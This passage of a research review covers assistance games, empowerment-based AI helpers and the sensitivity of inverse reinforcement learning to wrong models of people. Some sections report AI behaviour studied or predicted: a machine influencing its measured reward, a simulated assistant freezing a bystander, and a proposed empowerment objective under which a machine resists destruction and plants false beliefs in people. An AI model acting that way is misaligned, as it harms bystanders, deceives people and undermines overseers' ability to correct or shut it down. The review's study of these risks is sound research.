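The coordinator's options grow exponentially with the number of recipes. In the kitchen, the person has four possible actions, one for each ingredient and one for waiting. With two recipes there are 4², or 16, possible rules for the person. Each can be combined with any of the robot's four actions, so the coordinator has 64 options on every turn. With ten recipes it has more than four million. In general, the number of options is |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|, and the running time of exact methods for POMDPs grows exponentially with this number.

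Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid listing the rules. Each plan for the robot specifies how it would respond to each of the person's actions, so a planning program can work out the person's best action for each recipe directly and ignore every other rule. This leaves only the robot's four actions to search. With two ingredients and three recipes, according to Hadfield-Menell, the time to solve the game fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory and the newer one took 0.16 seconds.

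The solutions include some unexpected ways for the person to teach the robot. In one three-ingredient game, the robot begins with meat, which both meals need. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes at the same time, while one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste a turn if the person were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that they don't want soup.

These are still toy problems. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) say in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that planning over beliefs remains too slow for a robot to do while working with someone. They identify a class of games that can be solved exactly and quickly, and illustrate it with a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person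 places a block, then the robot places the last one.

Suppose the person wants the first shape and the robot initially gives it a 20% probability. The person places a block at the side. A robot using IRL assumes that someone who wanted the first shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the second would do it half the time. The probability of the first shape rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the first shape is below one third, the person cannot get it built, even by placing the first block on top.

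A robot that expects to be taught, however, concludes from a block at the side that the person wants the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have started with the top block, which rules out the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning about each other gives an optimal solution if every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the person's reward. The computation time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and of each player's actions. The office supplies example doesn't meet the second condition, because the person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward to send the right signal.

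Assistance games in general also have a limit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats for many rounds. In each round the person has a preference, which may be new, and takes an action. The assistant responds to that action without seeing the preference. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are already 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies.

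They give the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for such games. Over time, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The shortfall from that level halves roughly every time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold, or fourfold if the players begin with a shared code that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than this fraction unless two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

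This concerns the worst case, and many particular games, such as the one with the blocks, have perfect solutions that are easy to find. Some of the assumptions are more worrying. The person must follow their half of the algorithm, the sequence of preferences must not depend on what the assistant does, and the assistant must see the reward after every round. The last assumption is reasonable if the reward is a score in a game, but a real person's reward would have to be a measured signal, which a capable machine might influence.

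### The machine still needs a model of the person

To learn from an action in an assistance game, the machine needs the probability that the person would take that action for each possible θ. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the machine never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn these probabilities from data alone. The designer has to supply them, along with the starting probabilities of θ, and the machine's conclusions depend heavily on both. A model of ordinary human choice will also fail on evidence that the machine has corrupted. If the machine accidentally changes a rating from two stars to five, it may treat the five stars as the person's real rating.

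Fern and colleagues' assistant could learn how people behave only because their goals became visible. When a student picked up the gold, this confirmed that gold had been the goal, and the program could update its model of how people look for gold. No comparable event shows whether someone wanted their morning coffee. The shared reward does not rule out wrong explanations of the person's behaviour either, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too.

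The person in the original game is also perfectly rational. The method of Malik and colleagues relaxes this assumption and works with any model in which the person's choice probabilities depend on the values of their actions, such as the noisily rational model. Someone must still choose the model, and a craving that overrides a person's values does not fit this kind of model well.

The person and the robot must also interpret signals in the same way. Hadfield-Menell describes a practice area with no lava and two equally good routes through it. The person either likes or dislikes lava, and the robot must later choose between an area with lava and one without. If they agree that the left route means "I like lava" and the right route means "I don't", the robot will always choose correctly. The opposite code would work just as well, but if the person uses one code and the robot uses the other,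 the robot will always choose wrongly. If the person picks routes at random and the robot ignores them, neither can do better by changing alone, so they may never start to communicate.

Teaching is less fragile when the actions that teach also help complete the task. In simulated cooking with three ingredients and four recipes, Hadfield-Menell varied both how the person behaved and how the robot expected them to behave. When the person taught, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if the person's choices were noisy. When the person acted as though alone, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time if the person was rational and about 40% if not. This suggests that a moderately wrong model of the person need not be disastrous, at least when the simulated person is a good teacher.

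The person who is trying to quit coffee could also teach the machine, for instance by telling it that they are trying to quit. How much this helps depends on how the machine weighs the statement against the coffees. Suppose it assumes that people are 99 times as likely to say "I'm trying to quit" when it is true as when it is false. After 15 coffees in 20 mornings, the statement reduces the odds in favour of "wants coffee" from 22,000 to 1 to about 220 to 1, so the machine keeps making coffee.

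## The view that machines can help without inferring goals

The methods described so far all require the machine to work out what a person wants, and any of them can get it wrong. Some researchers therefore want machines to help people without inferring their goals. People often help each other this way. For example, we can open a door for a stranger carrying boxes without knowing where the boxes are going.

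A machine built on this idea would expand what people can do and let them choose their own goals. For the coffee drinker who is trying to quit, it would keep both coffee and an alternative available, without having to decide on which mornings drinking coffee was a mistake. Supporters also hope that such machines would leave people in control of their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their empowerment in the long run.

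### Measuring what a person can do

The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is based on the mutual information between a person's actions and the later state of the world:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state S, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the person's action A. The difference, H(S) − H(S | A), is large when many futures are possible and the person's action determines which one happens.

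Suppose someone in a room either asks for the door to open or says nothing, each half the time. If the door opens only on request, its state has one bit of uncertainty, and knowing what the person said removes all of it. The mutual information between the person's choice and the door's state is therefore 1 bit. If the door never opens, the mutual information is 0, because its state is already certain. It is also 0 if the door opens at random, because the request makes no difference. A faulty door that does the wrong thing one time in ten gives about 0.53 bits.

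These figures depend on how often the person takes each action. The original definition of empowerment removes this dependence by using the mix of actions that gives the highest mutual information. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) illustrates the difference with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent takes every action equally often, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. If it takes the unusual action half the time, which is the best mix, the mutual information is 1 bit, the correct value for a choice between two outcomes.

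### Clearing the way instead of guessing the goal

In *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) applied this measure to assistance. They add the person's estimated empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to whatever general reward the machine already has, such as a penalty for collisions.

In one illustration, a robot operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person to fit through, and doors C and D lead to the same place. A robot that infers goals may wrongly guess that the person is heading for B, and open only that door. A robot that maximises empowerment opens B and C. It gains nothing by opening A or D as well, because the person could not reach anywhere new.

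Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on a grid with a simulated person trapped by blocks that only the machine could move. The goal-inferring program kept a probability for each possible goal and updated it after each of the person's moves. The table shows the results of 100 trials in which the person started at the centre of the grid. The last column counts only successful trials.

| What the machine does | Person reaches the goal | Average steps |
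|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal, treating every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the machine mistakenly put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the machine no further evidence, and the two stayed stuck. Maximising the person's empowerment would have led the machine to move the block, since that gives the person more places to go. When the machine had a short and correct list of possible goals, however, goal inference was as reliable as maximising empowerment and nearly twice as fast.

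Du and colleagues also tested real people on *Lunar Lander*, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues used to study false beliefs. Twenty players shared the controls with a program that could override them but could not see the landing site. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the researchers used a rough substitute, which was how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten random continuations simulated from each position. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the program's reward included this measure as a bonus, and 17% when it did not. The program with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer.

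This is good evidence that empowerment can help real people, but not that it can replace goals. The reward for both programs also depended on landing at the right site. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the program overrode the player and kept the craft hovering.

### Estimating empowerment in larger tasks

The substitute measure works poorly in more complicated tasks. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) report that AvE did worse than a helper that moved at random in grids with more blocks. They developed Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), which works better on large tasks.

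ESR uses the actions that people do take, instead of the mix of actions that would give them the most influence. Myers and colleagues call the resulting measure *effective empowerment*:

Effective empowerment = E[ I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + … ]

Iₜ is the mutual information between the person's action at step t and the state of the world a random number of steps later, given the state at step t. γ is the discount factor.

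The change has a drawback. Someone who asks for the door one time in ten gets 0.47 bits from it, while someone who asks every time gets none, even though the door responds to both of them. Effective empowerment directs the machine towards options that people use, but it assigns no value to an exit that someone has never needed.

To estimate the measure, ESR trains neural networks to distinguish real futures from mismatched ones. The training data pair recorded moments with the states that followed them, and the method shuffles these to produce false pairs. One network scores how well a future fits the current state and the person's action. Another scores the fit without seeing the person's action. After enough training, the difference between the two scores is approximately, up to a constant,

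log [ P(future | current state, person's action) / P(future | current state) ]

The average of this quantity is the mutual information, so the machine can use it as a reward. If the person asks for the door to open and it does, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 and the reward is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the door stays shut whatever the person says, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero.

It is not obvious that a person with more influence will get more of what they want. Myers and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two:

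√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

Here β is the reliability of a noisily rational person, and the average reward lies between 0 and 1. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof has two main steps. First, over a long enough period, a person's present action predicts the state of the world only through what it reveals about their reward function. Second, a noisily rational person's actions can reveal a lot about their rewards only if some actions are much better for them than others, and a person in that position tends to earn a substantial reward.

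The theorem's assumptions are strong. It averages over all possible reward functions and treats every state as equally likely to be the one people want, so a burning kitchen counts as much as a clean one. Every state must be reachable, and the machine must look very far ahead. The guarantee also requires people to be noisily rational, although ESR itself does not, and this approach was supposed to avoid that kind of assumption. The theorem only gives a lower limit, so greater empowerment could still leave a particular person worse off.

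There is some evidence that the link holds in practice. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, found that effective empowerment correlated strongly with how well language models performed tasks on the web. But the study measured the models' influence over their own tasks, not the influence of a person the models were helping.

### Empowerment against reward inference in a kitchen

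Myers and colleagues used the cooking game *Overcooked* to compare ESR with a method that infers rewards. A program trained to imitate people played the human's part. The table shows the average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
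| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in every kitchen. In one game it waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot, then followed its lead and added another, even though a second pot was nearly full and finishing that soup looked quicker.

The comparison is only limited evidence for ESR, because reward inference was a weak baseline. It did about as well as random help in two kitchens and much worse in Cramped Room, where it presumably learned the wrong rewards and got in the way. This shows that inferring rewards can make a helper worse than one that acts at random, but a method with a better model of the players might have done much better. The researchers also did not test ESR with real people, who might respond to a helper differently from the imitation program.

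### Language models that stop at decisions

AI coding assistants often write long blocks of code that start well but then go wrong because the assistant has misjudged what the programmer intends. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to write only the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

Empowerment is connected to predictability because a person's next word cannot carry more information about the future than the uncertainty about the word itself. When the rest of a line of code is easy to guess, the programmer gains little influence by typing it. An assistant that finishes the line gets the programmer sooner to a choice that matters.

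To train an assistant without ratings from people, Ellis and colleagues cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to calculate the probability of the text that came next. The assistant learned to write the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. The running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.8, about what the researchers used in their simulations, the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.

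The researchers tested three small assistants on 554 competitive programming problems, with a larger language model playing the programmer. When Google's Gemma 3 played the programmer, it solved 17% to 18% of the problems with the new assistants and 7% to 10% with the best alternatives, which included untrained assistants and ones trained to write a fixed or random amount. The gains were less consistent with Meta's Llama 3.3, ranging from 28% against 17% for one assistant to 22% against 20% for another. The smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

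Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to short suggestions. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would rather use the newly trained one. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, with about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were roughly half as long.

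People evidently preferred an assistant that wrote less, but the study did not compare it with one that infers goals. The published results cover preferences and keystrokes but not whether people solved more problems. All the tasks were competitive programming exercises, and Ellis and colleagues expect that everyday code may need a better model of what programmers are likely to write.

They also suggest that future assistants could recognise when a person would predictably take an action, and take it for them. This could bring back the problem the approach was meant to avoid. If someone wants to quit coffee but drinks it on nine mornings out of ten, a machine that acts whenever a choice is at least 80% likely would make the coffee.

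### Choices that close off other choices

Some of the best decisions people make leave them with fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which limits where parents can go on holiday. Nobody wants a machine that discourages people from having children. The hovering spacecraft is a simpler case of the same problem, because a craft that has landed can no longer go anywhere else.

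People also avoid or remove options to protect themselves from temptation, like the walker who takes a detour around the donut shop. Someone who is giving up coffee may want the machine to throw the coffee away. A machine that only maximised empowerment would keep it, because throwing it away would leave the person with fewer options.

The measure also depends on which differences between outcomes the designer counts. Ten switches that each control a separate light give a person 10 bits of empowerment, while a door out of a burning room gives only 1. Effective empowerment avoids this mistake if the person ignores the switches, but it cannot show whether the things people do often matter to them.

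Du and colleagues propose combining empowerment with goal inference. A machine could pursue a goal it was confident about and otherwise try to empower the person. This seems sensible, but the machine would need a reliable way to judge its own confidence, and the confidently wrong inferences about the coffee drinker show how hard that can be.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Someone must also decide whom the machine should empower. Myers and colleagues point out that a designer could easily reverse the sign of the objective and use the machine to weaken political opponents. Harm can also be unintended, as when an assistant books all the best meeting rooms for a manager and makes it harder for everyone else to meet.

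Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this problem in small simulated grids that contained a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach their goal. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

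| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two are too large for that. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander as interference and freezes them to remove it. The other assistant already assumes in its estimates that the bystander will move at random, so it has less reason to freeze them.

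Maximising the user's empowerment was therefore safer for bystanders when the assistant was powerful, but it still weakened them in more than a quarter of the layouts at every level of ability. In one layout, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, it left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The figures in the last row may also understate the harm, since a random assistant that can freeze people presumably sometimes does so.

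An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had weakened the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned less reward. The sum also weights both people equally, which is only one possible choice, and no experiment can determine the right weights.

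### Sharing power among many people

A simple sum also allows a large gain for one person to outweigh the loss of another person's last remaining choice. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that limits such trades. They begin by replacing mutual information with a count of the goals that a person could attain. For each possible goal, C is the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, discounted for delay. An individual's power is then

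I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over all possible goals

They require ζ to be greater than 1, which favours reliable options, and suggest 2. With ζ = 2, two goals that a person can attain immediately and with certainty give log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. Four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits.

The power of a whole group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

The number ξ determines how strongly the formula protects the people with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so P is 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, P becomes negative however much the other gains. But the protection weakens as the group grows. With three people who start at 1 bit each, P would rise even if one lost their last choice, as long as the other two each went to more than 2 bits. ξ would have to be about 20 to rule out such a trade for the benefit of a million others.

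The full objective also combines power over time and across uncertain outcomes, and the machine maximises it only approximately, in case the formula has missed something important. Heitzig and Potham work out what such a machine would do in simple cases. It would offer people few options, because they make more mistakes when they have many. With ζ at 2, the best number of options is about six for someone with β = 2 and 19 for someone with β = 3. If a patient person gave the wrong order one time in ten, the machine would ask for confirmation once before acting.

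Other predictions are more worrying. The machine would usually let people pause it but not destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this allowed them to achieve more goals.

The evidence for this proposal is still mostly theoretical. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) reports a test of an earlier version on a small grid where a locked door blocked a simulated person's path. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

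Even this approach needs a model of human behaviour. To calculate C, the machine must predict how a person would act with each possible goal, including the mistakes they would make. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it needs the planner but not the reward function, and behaviour alone does not determine the planner either. If the model overestimates people's abilities, the machine may offer them choices they cannot use and count this as giving them power.

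## Does a slightly wrong model of people give a badly wrong goal?

Nearly every method described so far needs a model of how people act, and nobody expects that model to be exactly right. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goal, researchers can keep improving the model and expect IRL to improve with it. But if a small error can ruin the result, refining the model may never make IRL safe to rely on.

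### Which errors are harmless

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate compare two rules for turning reward functions into policies. The machine assumes that people follow a rule f, but they actually follow a rule g. It observes the policy g(R) of a person whose true reward function is R, and looks for a reward function R′ that would produce the same policy under its own rule, so that f(R′) = g(R). The analysis assumes unlimited data. The machine's rule is robust to the real one if every R′ it could find is equivalent to R. (There are some technical conditions too, such as that f can produce every policy that g can.)

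"Equivalent" can mean that R and R′ have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors each common model tolerates.

| What the machine assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| People are optimal | None | None |
| People are noisily rational | Any, if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | A wrong β |
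| People follow maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. If a person's β is 1 and the machine assumes 2, it infers half the true gap between any two options, so the ranking stays the same. The person who is trying to quit coffee but drinks it on three mornings out of four is outside the tolerated range, because they take the worse action most often.

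Under all three models, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can change even which policies are best. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2023 that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct answer, but left the question for later work.

### How far the inferred goal can drift

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions. They remove the parts of each function that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, scale what is left to a standard size, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. Most pairs of functions are nearly unrelated and have a distance of about 0.5. The machine's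 rule is ε-robust if the distance between the true and inferred functions never exceeds ε, and would also stay within ε if the machine's rule were correct.

They chose this distance because it limits how much reward a machine can lose by acting on the wrong reward function, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. In 2022, Hong and colleagues had used the ordinary distance between lists of rewards, under which two reward functions can be very close and still rank every policy in the opposite order.

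Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the common models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The choice between walking straight home and stopping at a park on the way illustrates why.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for going straight home | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for reaching the park | 0 | 18 |
| Reward for going home from the park | 1 | −19 |
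| Value of the park route at γ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Value of the park route at γ = 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.09 |

Suppose the walker has Function 1 and a discount factor of 0.89, and always takes the better route, so they go straight home. A machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 cannot rule out Function 2, because with that discount factor Function 2 also predicts going straight home. But if the machine adopts Function 2 and then plans with the walker's real discount factor, it will send them to the park. A machine that assumed 0.89 from the start would have ruled Function 2 out.

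Function 2 is Function 1 with potential shaping, which adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 for reaching the park and subtracts 20 for leaving it. These cancel exactly when the discount factor is 0.9, but at 0.89 they leave a difference of (0.9 − 0.89) × 20 = 0.2 in favour of the park. If the machine's discount factor were wrong by only 0.0001, shaping of 2,000 instead of 20 would produce the same 0.2 difference, so no wrong discount factor is close enough to the right one to be safe.

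This is an unlikely worst case, since hardly anyone loves arriving at a park and hates leaving it almost exactly as much. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to fail their test, even if the machine would do well with most others. They suggest limiting the reward functions that the machine considers. This could exclude such pairs, but the designer must avoid excluding the true function as well.

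Wrong transition probabilities cause the same kind of trouble. Suppose that on ice, a step to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down, each a third of the time. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average, 1, as a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. If steps to the left have the same rewards with the signs reversed, nobody could tell these two reward functions apart by watching someone on ice. On dry ground, where every step goes straight, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

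Even a tiny change in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. With β = 1, someone who values coffee 0.01 more than tea chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone who values it 0.01 less chooses it 49.75%. Skalse and Abate prove that considering only reward functions of a certain size does not solve this problem, because a reward function can be large in the parts that do not affect the ranking and very small in the parts that do.

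### Being wrong about the options

A machine may also be wrong about which options a person had, an error called choice-set misspecification. Suppose an office runs out of coffee for three days and someone drinks tea. A machine that assumes coffee was available, and that β = 1, will become 95% confident that they prefer tea, although their behaviour gave no evidence either way. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman and colleagues have shown that such errors can be catastrophic. To avoid this error, the machine needs more information about the person's situation rather than a better model of human psychology, because the person made no mistake.

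### Biased people can reveal more

Experiments are a better guide to what usually goes wrong than these proofs, which concern what could go wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight departures from perfect rationality, including random noise, over-optimism, an illusion of control, and several kinds of short-sightedness. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The machine observed up to 30 steps and calculated the exact probability of each reward function.

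When the machine had an exact model of how a person departed from rationality, seven of the eight departures, at some strength, revealed more about the reward function than perfect rationality did. Over-optimism revealed the most. Departures can reveal more because a rational person may act the same way under different reward functions. For example, a perfectly rational person who prefers coffee to tea always chooses coffee, however slight the preference. A noisily rational person sometimes chooses tea, and how often they do reveals how strong the preference is.

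Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged under most of them, but went off the road to overtake when the reward function gave enough weight to speed. The machine typically assigned the true reward function a probability of 50% when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44% for five steps, and 25% for seven, which is no better than guessing.

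But when the machine wrongly assumed that biased people were noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. In one grid, a short-sighted walker went to a nearby reward because they could not see far enough ahead to notice another. The machine inferred that the nearby reward was nearly as good as the other, or better. Misreading a bias can be worse than guessing, because the machine can become almost certain of something false, as with the coffee drinker, instead of staying at even odds.

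However, the machine's model of the person often did not need to be exact. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than the noisily rational model. A model that treated the person as short-sighted but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness also did better. This is encouraging for refining IRL. Still, each simulated person had a single bias, whereas real people have many at once, including some that psychologists may not know about.

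### Ignoring that people learn

People who are still discovering their own tastes pose a different problem. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, simulated a person choosing among four options over 50 rounds. Each option paid 1 with a fixed probability that the person did not know, and otherwise paid nothing. On each round the person requested an option, and the machine decided which one they got. Only the person saw the payment.

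The researchers trained machines to help people with five different learning strategies. The table shows the average change in total payment compared with no help.

| How the person learns | Machine knows the strategy | Machine assumes the person already knows their tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best option so far, with a few random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option if it pays, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
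| Chooses each option in proportion to its chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising but uncertain options, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Ignoring the person's learning was worse than not helping in four of the five cases. One reason is that early bad luck can become permanent. Suppose someone knows how much they like comedies and would like thrillers more, but the first few thrillers they try are poor. They go back to comedies, and a machine that always supplies their most frequent request will never show them another thriller. Chan and colleagues prove that such a person and machine can go on losing reward indefinitely. In a version where the machine could act first, a machine that allowed for learning made the person try the options, observed their later choices, and settled on the best option.

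As with biases, a rough model sometimes worked. A machine trained to help the first type of learner in the table also helped the next three. But one trained to help the almost optimal learner made four of the five types worse off, so overestimating how well people learn can do harm. Learners of the second type do poorly alone, but their requests reveal whether the last option gave a reward. With help, they did nearly as well as the best learner did without it.

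### Expecting people to teach

These experiments all used simulated people. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, tested a subtler error on data from 60 real people. Participants had moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents a point, so the experimenters knew what they were trying to do. The experimenters told some of them that a learner would see their route and the learner's points would add to their bonus.

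A robot can interpret a person's route literally, as an attempt to earn points, or pedagogically, as an attempt to teach. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass, and starts at even odds. If grass is allowed, someone who is not teaching will take the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher will always take the grass to show that it is allowed. When the person takes the pavement, a literal robot becomes two-thirds confident that grass is forbidden, while a pedagogic robot becomes certain. That certainty is unjustified if the person was not teaching.

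Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared reward, a literal robot paired with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot paired with someone who is not teaching, and their data were consistent with this. More surprisingly, the literal robot was at least as accurate even with people who had been asked to teach, though this difference could be due to chance. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the real teachers must have departed from the model. The literal model was a better fit for the routes of 30% of them. Simulating this mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's, so the mixture does not fully explain the result with real teachers.

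A model that predicted the teachers' behaviour much better did not make the pedagogic robot more accurate. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a better predictor can even be worse at inferring goals. Three people have goal A and six have goal B, and a third of each group do something ambiguous. One model has exactly these frequencies. Another has the wrong frequency for goal B, two-thirds instead of one-third, which makes the data only a quarter as likely as under the first model. Yet the first model gives the nine true goals a combined probability of 12.5%, and the second gives them 14.8%.

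The second model does better only because the machine starts with even odds between the goals, when B is twice as common. The model's error about behaviour happens to cancel the error in those odds. With the right starting odds, the first model would do just as well. The example still shows that a researcher cannot judge a model of people by its predictions alone, since the starting odds for a person's goals are often a guess.

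### When the demonstrator is nearly optimal

A recent bound is more reassuring. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a machine that chooses the environments in which a person demonstrates a task, such as the road conditions in a driving simulator. In each of these environments, the reward that the machine loses by acting on its inferred function satisfies, up to a constant factor,

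machine's loss ≤ (a term that shrinks with more demonstrations) + ε_mis

Here ε_mis is the most that the demonstrator's behaviour loses in any of the environments, compared with the best policy for their true reward function. A demonstrator who loses little therefore causes a limited error. No amount of data removes or increases this part of the error.

The bound needs strong assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the demonstrator must behave exactly as the machine's model predicts for some slightly different reward function, which must be the same in every environment. The allowed difference depends on the length of the task. With the settings in the paper's experiments, which had 100 steps, the weights of the two functions could differ by only about 0.000005, when the full set of weights had a size of at most 1. Villin and colleagues found that another of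 their theoretical thresholds was stricter than necessary in practice, and this one may be too. But the demonstrators in their experiments all fitted the machine's model, so the experiments do not show how much error in the model is tolerable.

The bound also compares the machine with the demonstrator. Someone who wants to quit coffee and drinks it on three mornings out of four is doing badly by their own standards. Even if the bound applied to them, it would allow the machine to do about as badly as they do.

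### What counts as a small error

The bound is consistent with Skalse and Abate's results because the two papers measure closeness differently. Suppose someone values coffee 0.01 more than tea, and the machine infers that they value it 0.01 less. This is the worst possible error by Skalse and Abate's distance, since it reverses the ranking and the distance ignores the size of the rewards. The same error is trivial by Villin and colleagues' measure, because being served tea leaves the person only 0.01 worse off each morning.

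Villin and colleagues also limit the size of the rewards, which excludes cases like Function 2. If every reward in the park example were between -2 and 2, using 0.9 instead of 0.89 would change the value of the park route by at most 0.02. The walker prefers the direct route by 0.11, so a machine that could infer the size of this preference, as it can with a noisily rational walker, would still recommend the direct route. But small errors can add up over a longer trip, which helps explain why the bound is so much stricter for long tasks.

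Skalse and Abate find a wrong β harmless, while Villin and colleagues' bound on the loss grows with the square of the error in β. These results seem to conflict because Villin and colleagues count a bonus for randomness along with the reward, as maximum-entropy methods do. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change how they rank policies on their own, but it changes how much they matter relative to this bonus.

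The simulations of biased people mostly concern larger errors. A short-sighted driver who leaves the road to overtake differs from a careful driver by much more than slight noise, so it is unsurprising that a model which assumes only slight noise gives bad results. When the model had the right bias at the wrong strength, it often worked fairly well, which suggests that typical small errors do much less harm than the worst case. Refining the model therefore seems worthwhile for tasks where designers can rule out strange reward functions and people do nearly what is best for them. Relying on IRL is much harder to justify where people regularly act against their own wishes.

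### Testing this on real people

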